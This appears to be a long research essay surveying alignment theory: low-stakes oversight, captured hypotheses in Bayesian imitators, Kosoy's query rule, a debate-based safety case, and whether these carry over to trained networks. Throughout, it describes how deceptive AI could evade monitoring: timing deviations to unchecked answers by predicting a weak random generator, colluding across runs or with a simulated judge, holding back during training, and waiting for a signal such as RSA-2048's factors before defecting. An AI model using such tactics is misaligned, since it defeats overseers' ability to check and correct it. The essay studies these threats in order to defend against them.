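Kosoy warns that individually harmless actions can form a dangerous sequence, which is a problem for any limit on harm per answer. The notes *low vs high stakes alignment* give a simple model in which a catastrophe has 100 preconditions, none harmful by itself. Christiano's definition measures the harm from a decision assuming that later decisions are good. By that measure, the first 99 preconditions do almost no harm and the last one does the full harm of the catastrophe.

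One option in the notes is to count each precondition as a harm in its own right. If the harm from the catastrophe would equal the whole budget of 1,000,000 units, each precondition then counts as 10,000 units, a thousand times the 10 units allowed per deviation. This accounting correctly shows that the setting is not low-stakes. A catastrophe would fit the budget only if it required at least 100,000 separate deviations.

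An agent may be able to serve its own ends without giving a wrong answer, because many tasks have several acceptable solutions and it can always choose the one that suits it. *Unexploitable search*, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, proposes training the system in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. When both players use their best strategies, neither exploits the freedom to choose among acceptable solutions.

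An imitator has less of this freedom than a system rewarded for any correct answer, because a check compares its answer with the overseer's own choice. Agents can still use the small influence that Cohen described. If they shift 50/50 choices to 60/40, it takes about 34,000 such choices at a 1% check rate to cut their odds a thousandfold. If they shifted only the choices that matter most to them, their odds would fall far more slowly.

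Slow harm also matters if people cannot follow it. In *Low-stakes alignment*, Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. He writes that things could still go badly wrong in "a thousand tiny pieces" that nobody understands. The overseer then has to judge each step in light of where the steps are leading.

### Answers that change their reader

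A persuasive answer can influence the person who later judges it. *Online guarantees and AI control* distinguishes two kinds of system. One treats the human's judgement as fixed and looks for the answer that scores best, while the other predicts how each possible answer would change the judgement and exploits that effect. Christiano considered guarantees about the first kind more useful for controlling AI.

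A simple way to protect the check on an imitator is to have the overseer answer the question without seeing the imitator's answer, then have a computer compare the two. Designers could also use people who have read none of the imitator's earlier answers, in case those answers have changed how the usual overseer thinks.

This does not protect the person who acts on an unchecked answer. One message that persuades an official to hand over a password could do more harm than thousands of wrong cost estimates. Fixed formats reduce this risk, as does dividing authority among several people who read different answers. But a reader who receives only numbers cannot notice flawed reasoning behind them, so very strict formats also remove one of the overseer's ways of catching mistakes.

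### Decisions that people cannot undo or divide

Some answers are high-stakes no matter how the designers arrange them. For example, nobody can take back published instructions for making a dangerous virus, and the first copy causes most of the damage. Christiano's limit does not apply to such decisions. He splits the alignment problem into low-stakes decisions and catastrophes, and says he knows how to define the first part but not quite how to formulate the second.

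Designers can send irreversible decisions to the real overseer before the system acts on them. The imitator that queries the overseer when its hypotheses disagree does something similar, but a fixed rule would send these decisions even when the hypotheses agree. If there are 100 such decisions a year and each takes an hour, the overseer would spend 100 hours a year on them, which is easily manageable.

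Someone still has to recognize which decisions are irreversible. If an imitator does this sorting, the sorting becomes high-stakes, because the imitator can label a dangerous decision as ordinary after a single deviation. It would be safer to list the actions that the system may take unaided and send everything else to the overseer. The list would be short at first, which would limit how useful the system could be.

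### Checks that the agents cannot foresee

The limit on deviations assumes that every deviation is equally likely to be checked. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* explains why the choice of which answers to check should come after the learner answers and be unpredictable to it. Any answer might then become training data, so the learner cannot behave well on the training data and badly elsewhere.

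Christiano thought that ordinary engineering would rarely need a cryptographically secure random number generator to choose which answers to check, but captured hypotheses call for more care. An ordinary generator is a short program, and agents who work out its next output can confine their deviations to answers that nobody will check. They then lose no weight, and the limit disappears. It would be better to get the randomness by measuring physical noise after the imitator has answered.

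The checks must also reach every part of the tree. *Handling adversarial errors* describes a system asked whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is odd or even. To test it, the designers ask about each half of the range and check that the answers are consistent. They then pick one half at random and repeat the process until they reach a single number, which they check by hand. If the system is wrong only about whether 1 is prime, its final answer is wrong, but a random path has only a 1 in 8,000 chance of reaching the error. Checking each answer independently with a probability of 1% would find the same error after about 100 runs, but would require many more checks.

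Christiano's *Active learning for opaque predictors* considers whether designers could use the predictor's output to find the questions most worth checking. Suppose a captured hypothesis and the true one each have half the weight and disagree on very few questions. Checking one of these questions eliminates the captured hypothesis, so the designers would like to find one quickly. With equal weights, they could look for questions on which the predictor is uncertain. If the captured hypothesis held 99.9% of the weight, the predictor would seem confident even on these questions, and the designers would need to see what each hypothesis predicts.

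Some evidence suggests that well-chosen checks can save work. *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (2023) simulated a forecaster that combined 225 experts over 50,000 predictions and chose which outcomes to look up. It looked up a small share of them and did only slightly worse than a forecaster that saw them all. The simulated experts were not trying to avoid checks, though, so a designer facing captured hypotheses would want to keep some random checks as well.

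### Verdicts that are right

An imitator of a person who works alone has an advantage here, because the overseer's answer is correct by definition. Occasional slips, such as a tired overseer pressing the wrong key, count as errors by the true hypothesis, but they add only a little to the limit on deviations under the rule that halves weights.

In later rounds of amplification, however, checks also reward any fault the overseer picks up from the previous model. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with AI systems that do safety research. Training for human approval leaves the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch, and systems with the same training tend to make the same ones.

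Their argument also weakens the case for dividing decisions. A hundred separate findings are much less informative if the same hidden assumption affects all of them, and someone who treats them as independent will be far too confident. Bowkis and colleagues think existing methods of dividing difficult judgements may fail because they have no good way to combine evidence with shared errors. The 100 tunnel figures have this weakness too, since one wrong belief about the local rock could distort them all.

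### A safety case that tolerates errors

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) applies the low-stakes idea to a specific system. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular way. The one in this paper concerns a slightly superhuman AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results.

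The agent works in a sealed data centre with no outside connection. It receives a question, runs for perhaps 12 hours, returns something like a research paper, and the operators then reset the data centre. Its training uses debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer, a judge picks the winner and training rewards the winner. The safety case has four main claims:

1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game well.
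2. A system that plays well gives wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps that share small during use.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The fourth claim is the low-stakes assumption. Buhl and colleagues suppose that successful sabotage takes at least Z bad actions and argue that the agent cannot take that many in one run. They cautiously assume that every remaining error does as much harm as a skilled adversary could cause. A separate model also examines the finished paper through several debates, and people use the paper only if it passes them all.

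Suppose a run contains 10,000 actions, an average of 0.1% of them (10 per run) are bad, and sabotage takes 50 bad actions. If bad actions were independent, the chance of 50 or more in a run would be below one in 10^18. But an average rate of 0.1% over 1,000 runs also allows 10,000 bad actions in a single run and none in the others. To rule this out, the designers need to limit the number of bad actions in each run, not just the average.

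Buhl and colleagues recognize that the argument fails if separate runs can coordinate. Resetting the data centre prevents the agent from leaving itself messages, but they note that copies of the same system might coordinate without communicating. Captured hypotheses can do this because the same agents can decide in advance which run to sabotage, then recognize it without any memory of earlier runs.

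Buhl and colleagues' system evaluates every action instead of relying on occasional checks, so fewer errors should go unnoticed. To make this practical, it uses a simulated human judge. Because the judge is itself an imitator, capture is again possible, now in the part of the system that decides what counts as an error. Buhl and colleagues think deliberate misrepresentation by the judge, perhaps in collusion with the agent, is the main way the simulation could fail. They suggest testing whether the judge is capable of this, and hope their other measures against scheming will also work on judges.

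Another researcher worried that unfamiliar questions could make the simulated judges unreliable. Buhl, who comments as Marie_DB, replied that the designers would keep the questions similar to those in training and could also keep training the judges. Buhl agreed with a critic that the low-stakes claim is the weakest part of the safety case.

The safety case's error formula has a second term that does not appear in Christiano's. Besides ρ × k × √T, the loss includes ρ × ε′ × T, where ε′ is the share of errors that remains after successful debate training. If each error does up to 10 units of harm and ε′ is 0.1%, this adds 10,000 units over a million actions and 1,000,000 over 100 million. Retraining cannot remove errors that the judge never notices, so the total harm grows for as long as the system is in use.

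Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong argument of this kind. One gap is that they know of no reliable way to show that a system isn't holding back during training to avoid learning certain strategies. When the stakes are higher, they suggest applying the same oversight to possible actions before the system chooses one. They also hope that people's worst errors of judgement will concern less serious matters.

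Two 2026 papers strengthen some parts of this case and weaken others. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* found that debate makes models less likely to earn high ratings from an AI judge without doing the task properly. It leaves to future work the tasks that no automatic test can score, where such oversight would be most valuable. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports five experiments with 507 people. The researchers recorded the judges' beliefs beforehand to separate the effect of the debate from what the judges already knew. The results support using human judges but give reason to be wary of replacing them with weaker models.

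*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes how alignment researchers use safety cases. They tend to write one after development to justify deployment, whereas engineers in other safety-critical industries use one to manage hazards throughout a system's life. This matters for the low-stakes claim because a setting can stop being low-stakes. Buhl and colleagues note that continued training could make the agent more capable, so that sabotage takes fewer bad actions than it did when the designers wrote the safety case.

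Bowkis and colleagues, who include three of the four researchers behind the safety case, are more cautious about using such systems for alignment research. In most fields, later work exposes earlier mistakes, but an overconfident safety assessment could lead people to deploy a misaligned AI before anyone finds the error. A research paper that may be low-stakes when the agent writes it becomes high-stakes if people rely on it to decide whether the next system is safe.

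## How much weight captured hypotheses hold against the true one

Some decisions stay high-stakes however the designers divide them, and for these the imitator must not deviate even once. The number of queries this takes depends mainly on the ratio ε/δ, where ε is the total prior weight of all the captured hypotheses and δ is the prior weight of the true one. One overseer could answer the necessary queries in half a year if the ratio is about a thousand, but no number of overseers could answer enough if it is 2^100.

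Christiano, Kosoy and Cohen argued about this ratio in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. They nearly agreed on how the number of queries depends on it, but not on how large it is.

### How a lone dissenter forces a query

Christiano's hard case has N equally weighted hypotheses, all but one of them captured, and N possibly catastrophic decisions. On each decision, a single hypothesis disagrees with the rest. On one dangerous decision, that hypothesis is the true one and all the others are wrong. Nobody can tell in advance which decision this is, so the imitator has to query every time.

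Cohen noticed that the decisions are not quite interchangeable, because the overseer's answers eliminate captured hypotheses. At the dangerous decision, one answer eliminates all that remain, and the queries stop. If that decision is equally likely to come at any point, 1,024 hypotheses lead to about 512 queries on average. Cohen agreed that this doesn't change the conclusion. The number of queries still grows in proportion to N (one divided by the true hypothesis's weight), and the limit he had proved for his own imitator was worse.

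### Kosoy's rule for when to answer

In Christiano's case, captured hypotheses hold almost all of the prior probability. Kosoy proposed a rule that needs far fewer queries if captured hypotheses hold only a small part of the prior probability and most alternatives to the true hypothesis are ordinary mistakes. The simplest version of the rule assumes yes-or-no questions, an overseer who always gives the same answer to the same question, and hypotheses that make definite predictions.

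1. At the start, the imitator discards every hypothesis with a prior weight below δ.
2. For each question, it adds up the prior weights of the remaining hypotheses that predict "yes", and does the same for "no".
3. It gives the answer with more weight if the lead is greater than ε, or if no remaining hypothesis predicts the other answer.
4. Otherwise it queries the overseer and discards every hypothesis that the overseer's answer contradicts.

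Suppose ε is 0.05 and the question is whether to run a program. If hypotheses with a total weight of 0.40 predict "yes" and hypotheses with a total weight of 0.30 predict "no", the imitator answers "yes". Captured hypotheses can hold at most 0.05 of the 0.40, so honest hypotheses hold at least 0.35, which is still more than 0.30. If the weights are 0.32 and 0.30, captured hypotheses could account for the lead, so the imitator queries.

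To count the queries, let P be the total prior weight of the hypotheses that remain. The imitator queries only when the two sides differ by at most ε, so neither side can weigh more than (P + ε)/2. The overseer's answer eliminates one side completely. P starts at one or less, so after n queries

P ≤ ε + 2^(−n).

Let ε be 2^(−10) and δ be 2^(−20). After 20 queries, P is at most 2^(−10) + 2^(−20). Each remaining hypothesis weighs at least 2^(−20), so at most 1,025 remain. Every further query eliminates at least one, and the true hypothesis always survives, so there are at most 1,024 more queries, for a total of at most 1,044. The same reasoning gives a general limit of log₂(1/δ) + ε/δ. Kosoy writes it as roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ, which differs by at most a constant factor when ε is larger than δ.

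| Captured weight ε | True weight δ | Ratio ε/δ | Limit on queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^(−1,010) | 2^(−1,000) | 1/1,024 | 1,000 |
| 2^(−10) | 2^(−20) | 1,024 | 1,044 |
| 2^(−1,000) | 2^(−1,010) | 1,024 | 2,034 |
| 2^(−10) | 2^(−40) | 1.1 billion | about 1.1 billion |
| 2^(−1,000) | 2^(−1,100) | 2^100 | about 1.3 × 10^30 |

A very low weight for the true hypothesis is therefore acceptable, provided that the captured hypotheses start with a similarly low weight. If they started with 2^100 times the weight of the true one, an overseer who answered one query every second would need about 4 × 10^22 years to answer enough queries.

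Christiano accepted that this settles the number of queries for a Bayesian predictor and an overseer who never answers at random. If the overseer's answers are partly random, he expected the number of queries to grow with the square of the ratio, because agents can then shift probabilities slightly instead of contradicting the overseer. A ratio of 1,024 would mean about a million queries, which would take 500 years of full-time work at an hour per query. Cohen also warned that random answers can break arguments of this kind. If the probability of a query at step t is 1/t, it tends to zero, but the expected number of queries grows without limit, reaching about 14 after a million steps and 21 after a billion.

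The rule keeps captured hypotheses from deciding the answer, but does not guarantee the answer is right. If the hypotheses holding most of the honest weight make a mistake, the imitator makes it too. Kosoy assumes that a predictor without captured hypotheses would be safe, but would like a formal reason to believe it.

Designers also need to know ε and δ, which Kosoy admits will not be easy. In the example with weights of 0.40 and 0.30, suppose captured hypotheses actually hold 0.20, all of it behind "yes". The honest weight is then 0.30 for "no" and 0.20 for "yes", but the imitator still runs the program. Setting ε too high avoids this error but leads to more queries. Christiano expected an efficient learner to run one hypothesis most of the time, whereas this rule has to run all the remaining ones, which could multiply the computation per answer by ε/δ.

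### Whether the captured program is shorter

Christiano gave a significant probability to the ratio of captured to true weight being 2^100 or more, and believed that Yudkowsky did too. In his example of a 100-bit gap between trillion-bit models, he treated the gap as a percentage of total length, while Cohen had been thinking of random noise in the number of bits. If the noise never favours the captured model by more than ten bits, the ratio for that pair is at most 1,024, however large the models are. A gap of 0.01% of a trillion bits is 100 million bits, and even 0.00000001% is 100 bits.

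Christiano allowed for one exception, in which a model might keep its skills largely separate from its values. An honest model and a treacherous one could then share nearly all of their trillion bits and differ only in a short description of what to do with those skills.

Cohen's best guess was that the captured program is longer than an honest one, because it has to compute the overseer's real answer and also determine when and how to deviate from it. The part that computes the real answer is itself an honest predictor, so it should be simpler than the whole program.

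Christiano replied that part of a computation can be longer than the program that produces it. For example, a short program might write out a very long program and run it as part of the same computation. Storing the long program directly would take far more bits than storing the short one. The long program could be a detailed simulation of the overseer, and the short one could contain agents who work out what that simulation should be. Removing the agents and keeping their simulation would make the hypothesis longer.

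The obvious response is to copy the agents' reasoning as well and leave out only their goals. Christiano thought this was the central issue. If it always worked, the simplest hypothesis would be honest and designers would need no other protection. Cohen said his main view was that it does always work, and that he worked on safeguards in case he was wrong. Christiano considered that view clearly wrong for predictors with unlimited computing power, where simple universes produce agents. He thought it was probably wrong for smaller models too, but wanted someone to study those more seriously. Cohen was not convinced, because the agents might add meaningful overhead.

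Christiano's reply refutes the general rule that a part is simpler than the whole, but does not show that the captured program is shorter. The comparison between the agents and a direct search for important predictions depended on the same question. If the two programs differ by no more than 15 bits, as Cohen tentatively thought in that debate, an overseer could answer the necessary queries in 16 years. A difference of 100 bits, Christiano's figure, would rule the method out.

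### Many variants of one captured program

Cohen noticed that if a single hypothesis holds all of the captured weight, even a huge ratio requires only one query, because the hypothesis triggers a query when it first deviates and the overseer's answer eliminates it. The number of queries grows with the ratio only if the captured weight is divided among many hypotheses.

Christiano thought it would be. If a captured program is 100 bits shorter than the true one, anyone can add 100 arbitrary bits to it. There are 2^100 ways to do this, and each produces a captured program about as long as the true one, with about the same weight. Cohen accepted the point.

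However, if the added bits have no effect, all the variants deviate on the same question and one answer eliminates them. To use up the overseer's time, the bits have to change when the agents deviate. Christiano noted that the bits could be useful instead of padding, and *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* suggests programs have plenty of room for them. Xu estimates that by the time an inductor faces an important decision, its data will have ruled out all programs shorter than about a million bytes. A universe with agents in it might need only 10 to 1,000 of those bytes, and the rest could specify what the agents want and which decisions they care about.

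### Whether captured hypotheses deviate together

The timing of the deviations can therefore matter more than the ratio. Suppose that there are 2^100 captured hypotheses, each with the same weight as the true one, and that a fixed share of those remaining deviates on each query.

| Share that deviates on the same question | Queries needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 660 |
| 1% | about 6,900 |
| One in a million | about 69 million |
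| One hypothesis at a time | about 1.3 × 10^30 |

If Cohen is right that the most important decisions attract many of the agents, the shares would be large, and the overseer's answers on those decisions would eliminate most of the captured weight. The only captured hypotheses left to compare with the true one would be those whose agents had picked a moderately important moment at random.

Christiano did not think competent agents would choose a moment when the imitator was almost certain to query. Cohen answered that competition can leave everyone worse off, as when firms undercut one another until none makes a profit. Christiano thought the comparison failed because those firms have no other market. He thought captured agents were more like firms that can sell in any of many countries, with more countries than firms, and such firms would avoid a crowded one.

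Christiano argues that with a billion queries and a billion captured hypotheses, the designers should expect to lose at least as much as the billionth-best opportunity is worth. Because queries are partly random, he also gives a version with two billion hypotheses. Some of the two billion best opportunities must have at most a 50% chance of being queried, and an agent who takes one of these can expect at least half the value of the two-billionth best.

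This argument assumes that the query probabilities are fixed before the agents choose, which Christiano acknowledged he had not justified. Cohen rejected the assumption because in his design a deviation causes its own query. His answer is convincing while the overseer keeps answering queries, but it does not help if the designers stop after a billion. Cohen was less worried about a fixed total because he cared about the percentage of questions that need a query in the long run. An attack that the imitator only delays could still count as a success if the delay is long enough.

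A commenter asked why the agents would not cooperate by spreading out their deviations until the overseer was exhausted. Cohen replied that they act only once and cannot influence one another, and that an agent who lets the others go first gains just as much from their sacrifice. Similarly, people who wait for fruit on public trees to ripen lose it to those who pick it slightly early. A program could specify agents that always cooperate, but if such agents rarely evolve naturally, specifying them takes extra bits, which lowers the program's weight.

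Another commenter suggested that agents might share enough goals to help one another. An agent with a 0.1% chance of taking control might prefer that another captured agent succeed. Cohen thought this was possible but uncommon, since agents from one simulated universe would probably find little to value in a world run by agents from another. Nobody in the discussion had a model that could predict how large a share would deviate together.

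### Whether a huge ratio would mean that we live in a simulation

Kosoy at first argued that designers need not worry about a huge ratio. The ratio is large only if a malign simulation gives a much shorter account of our universe's laws. In that case, we would almost certainly be living in such a simulation ourselves, and AI risk would be a minor concern by comparison, because the simulators would probably shut the simulation down once their attack was over.

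Christiano objected that people need not share the predictor's beliefs. The simplest program that predicts well might work by reasoning about which parts of the world are important, but this is no reason to think that reality works that way. The argument requires the prior designers write down to match the one people hold. He doubted that they would match, partly because people who write down a prior can make philosophical mistakes that the agents know how to exploit.

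Kosoy replied that anyone who does not believe a predictor's conclusions should use a different predictor. Kosoy also found it hard to see how a simulation could make the laws of physics shorter, unless the physical constants had values that only a simulation would explain.

Kosoy later withdrew the claim and added a note to the original comment saying it was wrong. Kosoy came to agree that the simulation hypothesis can shorten the bridge rules without shortening the laws of physics. In the invented example with programs of 1,200 and 1,190 bits, both programs used 300 bits for the laws and starting state of a universe, so the captured program's whole advantage came from locating the transcript in fewer bits.

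In episode 14 of AXRP (2022), a podcast about AI safety research, Kosoy described this as a failure of agreement. Roughly, under Aumann's agreement theorem, people who start with the same prior and know each other's conclusions cannot continue to disagree. But an AI that defines its prior from its own point of view does not share its users' prior, so it can see the same evidence as they do and become convinced that it is in a simulation, even though its users should not. Wyeth once made a similar argument from the universal prior's beliefs to our own, and *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* lists Kosoy among the people whose conversations helped change his view.

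So a ratio of 2^100 is possible even if people have no reason to doubt their surroundings. Kosoy used this figure in the interview as an example of what an attack might gain by saving 100 bits.

### A separate allowance for bridge rules

If the agents gain their advantage from shorter bridge rules, a different prior might remove it. Kosoy proposes to do this by drawing the physics from the universal prior and the bridge rules from random finite automata, with very large automata being common. The probability that an automaton has n states falls only slightly faster than 1/n. For example, if it is proportional to n^(−1.01), about 87% of the automata have more than a million states.

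This changes any hypothesis's weight by at most a constant factor compared with the universal prior. A change that small could still matter because, as Kosoy points out, the agents' advantage is also only a constant factor. Kosoy hoped to prove that two agents with this prior, in the same universe and with roughly the same information, would reach similar conclusions.

Christiano worried about universes that run every possible program. Kosoy answered that the bridge rule needed to select one program's output is very unlikely to appear in a large random automaton. But an honest bridge rule also has to appear there by chance. Kosoy did not explain why a long honest rule would avoid the same penalty, or why the agents' shorter rule would lose its advantage, which leaves an important gap in the sketch.

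Christiano also doubted that bridge rules were the only weakness. Agents might also exploit the choice of programming language, or facts about logic and mathematics that they have learned during their history and that the prior ignores. Kosoy expected most flaws in a prior to affect ε and δ about equally. A flaw that multiplies both by a thousand leaves their ratio unchanged, so designers would need to find only the flaws that affect one more than the other.

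### Matching the agents' own reasoning

Christiano preferred a strategy that did not require designers to find every flaw in advance. He wanted the predictor to be "epistemically competitive", meaning that it can improve its beliefs in the same ways as an agent inside one of its hypotheses. If the agents infer that only important decisions are worth simulating, the predictor should infer this too and give more weight to the possibility that it really is helping with an important decision.

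Suppose the agents gain 40 bits by ignoring unimportant decisions. If the predictor applies the same reasoning to the true hypothesis, that hypothesis also gains about 40 bits, and the ratio of the captured hypotheses' weight to its weight falls by a factor of about a trillion. Christiano added that designers would have other serious problems if agents inside the system could reason better than the system.

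Kosoy did not understand the proposal and asked for a reference. The difficulty is to build a predictor that can keep up with its own hypotheses. Kosoy pointed out that a captured hypothesis is an efficient program that knows about both the agents' universe and the one they are attacking, which suggests that an efficient program can consider both possibilities at once. Christiano replied that the agents have an easier job because they can think about a short list of hypotheses, while the predictor has to search a vast number.

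Kosoy answered that the predictor does not have to find every hypothesis, as long as it finds the true one. Perhaps a search that finds a captured hypothesis will also find whatever that hypothesis has found, including an accurate model of the overseer. This would be very useful, because a captured hypothesis could not do well without the predictor also finding the true one. Kosoy thought the principle was plausible but did not know how to prove it.

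### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) proposes a theory without bridge rules. In the usual models of an ideal agent, the agent is outside the physical world and receives observations from it, so every hypothesis needs a bridge rule to specify where in the world those observations come from. Kosoy and Appel instead treat the agent as a program that the universe may or may not run.

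Their hypotheses describe the physical state of the universe and the outputs of computer programs. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform determines from such a hypothesis which programs the universe runs. The universe runs a program that outputs either 0 or 1 if the physical world would differ depending on the output, for instance because a screen displays it. If the world would be the same either way, the universe need not be running the program. If the two outputs lead to probability distributions that overlap by 30%, there is at most a 30% chance that the universe does not run the program.

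An agent that knows its own source code can then locate itself by working out where the universe runs that code, and on which inputs. The true hypothesis no longer needs hundreds of bits for bridge rules, so hypotheses captured by agents in another universe have a much smaller advantage over it. Kosoy and Appel say that such attacks are still possible but no longer make the captured hypotheses overwhelmingly more likely than the true one. They expect this to be enough for defences that act only when the plausible hypotheses agree. A gap of 500 bits would defeat such defences, because the captured hypotheses would have 2^500 times the weight of the true one.

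Kosoy and Appel proved many properties of the bridge transform, but they did not prove any limit on how badly an agent using it might perform. The claim about captured hypotheses rests on an informal argument. In the AXRP interview, Kosoy conjectured that an agreement theorem holds for physicalist agents, because they do not treat their own point of view as special. If the conjecture is true, it would be much harder for a physicalist AI to believe in a simulation that its users have good reason to reject.

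The theory also has a strange consequence, which Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle. An agent that follows the theory can never prefer a universe that runs fewer computations, other things being equal. It must therefore consider the destruction of everything the worst possible outcome, though most people can imagine worlds worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel are unsure whether to change the theory or accept this consequence. They suggest it may cause less trouble in iterated amplification with an imitated human, because that system does not have to learn the human's values as a separate goal.

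Designers might not have to build physicalism in. Kosoy said in the interview that an ordinary agent might discover it as one of its own hypotheses, if it had a computer that could run a short version of its source code. But Kosoy and Appel expect a highly intelligent ordinary agent to give physicalism a low prior weight and to need a lot of data to learn it. Captured hypotheses could keep their advantage until then.

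## Whether results about ideal inductors hold for trained networks

The estimates of captured and true weight describe a predictor that considers a vast number of hypotheses at once. The most capable predictors that engineers build are instead neural networks, programs with up to billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers train a network by gradient descent, repeatedly measuring its error on some examples and changing every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This produces a single set of parameters rather than a list of weighted hypotheses, so it is unclear how far the results about queries and deviations apply to trained networks.

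### One network instead of a weighted set

Hubinger raised this problem in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, objecting that Cohen's paper avoided the difficulty by assuming the imitator is a perfect Bayesian. Another researcher replied that the paper uses Bayes' rule to represent the training process, and that the hypotheses it selects can still be agents with harmful goals. Hubinger accepted this but still thought most of the danger came from the ways gradient descent is not Bayesian.

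In his view, the most important difference is that gradient descent searches locally. It moves from one network to similar ones until it reaches one that predicts well, without evaluating the others that would have predicted equally well. Hubinger compared the result to keeping only the hypothesis with the highest weight. In the earlier example of a harmful program on a server, Cohen's imitator would probably query the overseer, because the true hypothesis disagrees with the heavier captured one. A training process that finds only the heaviest hypothesis produces the captured one, and it can't detect the disagreement because it never computes the true hypothesis's prediction.

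The limit on deviations in low-stakes settings has the same weakness, because it assumes that the imitator follows a weighted majority of its hypotheses. Cohen noted that the guarantee is far worse for a predictor that follows only the heaviest hypothesis, because each error may eliminate just one hypothesis. In the example where checks could reveal at most 1,000 deviations by an imitator that follows the majority, the limit would be about 10^301 for one that follows the heaviest hypothesis. Captured hypotheses could come close to this worst case if their agents chose different moments to deviate.

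Kosoy thought Hubinger's first objection was unfair. Kosoy argued that even a perfect Bayesian can be captured, so a solution for that case is progress, and that the lack of good mathematical models of deep learning is a separate and broader problem. Kosoy also expects any effective learning algorithm to approximate Bayesian prediction, meaning that it needs only a reasonable amount of data to learn whatever is plausible under some rich prior. Hubinger agreed that gradient descent must be doing something roughly Bayesian, but doubted that this would give designers error bounds or a way to find the several best hypotheses. His doubt seems justified for the query method, because a bound on the data a learner needs can limit its errors but does not supply the predictions of hypotheses that training did not select.

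Cohen replied that any highly intelligent predictor has to consider rival explanations. A scientist thinks of several hypotheses and designs experiments to tell them apart, and a listener may wonder which of two things a speaker meant. Cohen therefore expected a capable network to consider any explanation a human could think of. Hubinger answered that gradient descent does not have to consider rival explanations itself. Evolution cannot do science, but it produced people who can, and gradient descent might produce a network that can.

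If Hubinger is right, the rival explanations exist only inside the trained network, and no separate procedure compares them. The network could have goals of its own, and could then hide a disagreement between explanations that would have led the designers to ask the overseer.

### Looking for a network that disagrees

Kosoy's idea of comparing a population of networks might recover the missing disagreement. Designers could start each network from a different random point, or add noise to the training so that each run produces a different network. Hubinger replied that networks from the same training process tend to behave very similarly. He cited evidence that large networks vary little from run to run and that this variation will probably keep shrinking as networks grow.

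A group of networks is much less useful when its members share errors. Suppose each of ten networks gives the same harmful answer to 1% of questions of a certain kind. If their errors are independent, all ten will give that answer on one question in 10^20. But if a tenth of each network's errors come from a quirk that all ten share, they will all give it on at least 0.1% of the questions. Adding a hundred more networks with the same quirk would not lower that minimum.

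Another reader had this worry about networks that stand in for samples from a Bayesian posterior, and thought that using a group of them instead of one would reduce the problem but not eliminate it. Cohen agreed that the errors could be correlated and said he claimed to solve the problem only for idealized Bayesian reasoning. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse such groups where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers all the relevant possibilities.

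In one of Kosoy's proposals, the designers search for disagreement directly by training a second network to make the opposite of each prediction, then comparing how long the training takes or how large the parameters become. Suppose the original network predicts that the overseer will run a program. If a network that predicts a refusal is almost as easy to train on the same transcript, the designers should ask the overseer. This could expose a rival prediction that random starting points would miss. However, it needs a new training run for every answer, and the designers would have to decide how close in difficulty the two networks must be before they ask, because a large network can usually learn one arbitrary exception.

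### Practice in artificial worlds

Kosoy also proposed training a network to recognize when it should not answer. The network would practise in many artificial worlds, drawn from a prior that favours simple programs and limits their computing power. In each world it would learn from observations and choose between making a prediction and asking for help. Asking would earn zero, and a prediction would earn

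1 − (1 − a) × (the largest value of (p + b)/(q + b) over all possible answers).

Here p is the probability the network assigns to an answer, and q is the true probability, which the designers know because they created the world. The designers choose a and b, both between 0 and 1. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.01, a perfect prediction scores 0.1. A network that assigns a probability of 0.99 to a harmful answer when the true probability is 0.02 scores −29, so one such mistake cancels 290 perfect predictions. Kosoy thought this exact formula was probably not quite right, but that something like it might work.

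Mistakes during practice would do no harm, and agents inside the network would learn little about our universe from artificial worlds. The designers could also measure how often the network fails. If it runs without failure in n artificial worlds, each for as long as they plan to use it, the chance of failure in use should be on the order of 1/n. Kosoy admitted that this would take a prohibitive amount of resources as it stands, but the amount does not grow exponentially.

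Hubinger objected that a deceptive network could behave well until it had proof that training was over. His example was a network that waits to see the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number whose factors nobody knew. The designers could not test for this because they could not produce the factors themselves. Kosoy answered that nothing can reveal the end of training if the real world is another draw from the same prior. Hubinger thought this was unrealistic because any competitive system would need text from the internet, from which it could learn the year and how closely people were watching.

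Kosoy replied that the weak point was then the assumption that the prior covers the real world, and that Cohen's Bayesian imitator makes the same kind of assumption. This is correct, but the assumption is more demanding for Kosoy's network. The network must be unable to distinguish our world from artificial ones, however much text it processes, whereas Cohen's imitator needs only a hypothesis that accurately describes one person.

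They also disagreed about whether a training process that can find a deceptive network could find an honest one just as easily. Kosoy argued that a network that makes a false prediction on purpose must know the prediction is false, so a process powerful enough to produce it should also be able to produce one that uses the same knowledge to ask for help. Hubinger replied that training might find only a short instruction to work out how to achieve some goal, and the sophisticated reasoning would appear when the network runs. Almost any simple goal would do, because a deceptive network behaves well during training whatever its goal is. An honest network would have to contain the designers' actual objective, which could take much longer to describe.

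Kosoy answered that the objective in this proposal is short, since it is only the reward for good predictions. That is a strong reply if the network can't distinguish training from deployment. If it can, a simple harmful goal can earn the same reward during training, and the shortness of the honest objective may not be enough.

### From many authors to one overseer

Today's systems are also far from imitating one trusted person. A large language model first learns to predict text by many authors, so it has to infer from the context whose writing it is predicting. Developers then train it by reinforcement learning, in which it tries out responses and those that score well become more likely. After this training, it produces the kind of response that scored well, which may differ from anything a particular author would have written.

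Cohen and Hutter's argument that an imitator would be safe therefore does not cover the finished system. To use such a model in HCH, designers would need to train or prompt it to predict the overseer alone, then show that this had worked.

Adam Shimi pointed out that developers will have a strong incentive to abandon imitation if another kind of AI can do much better than the person being imitated.

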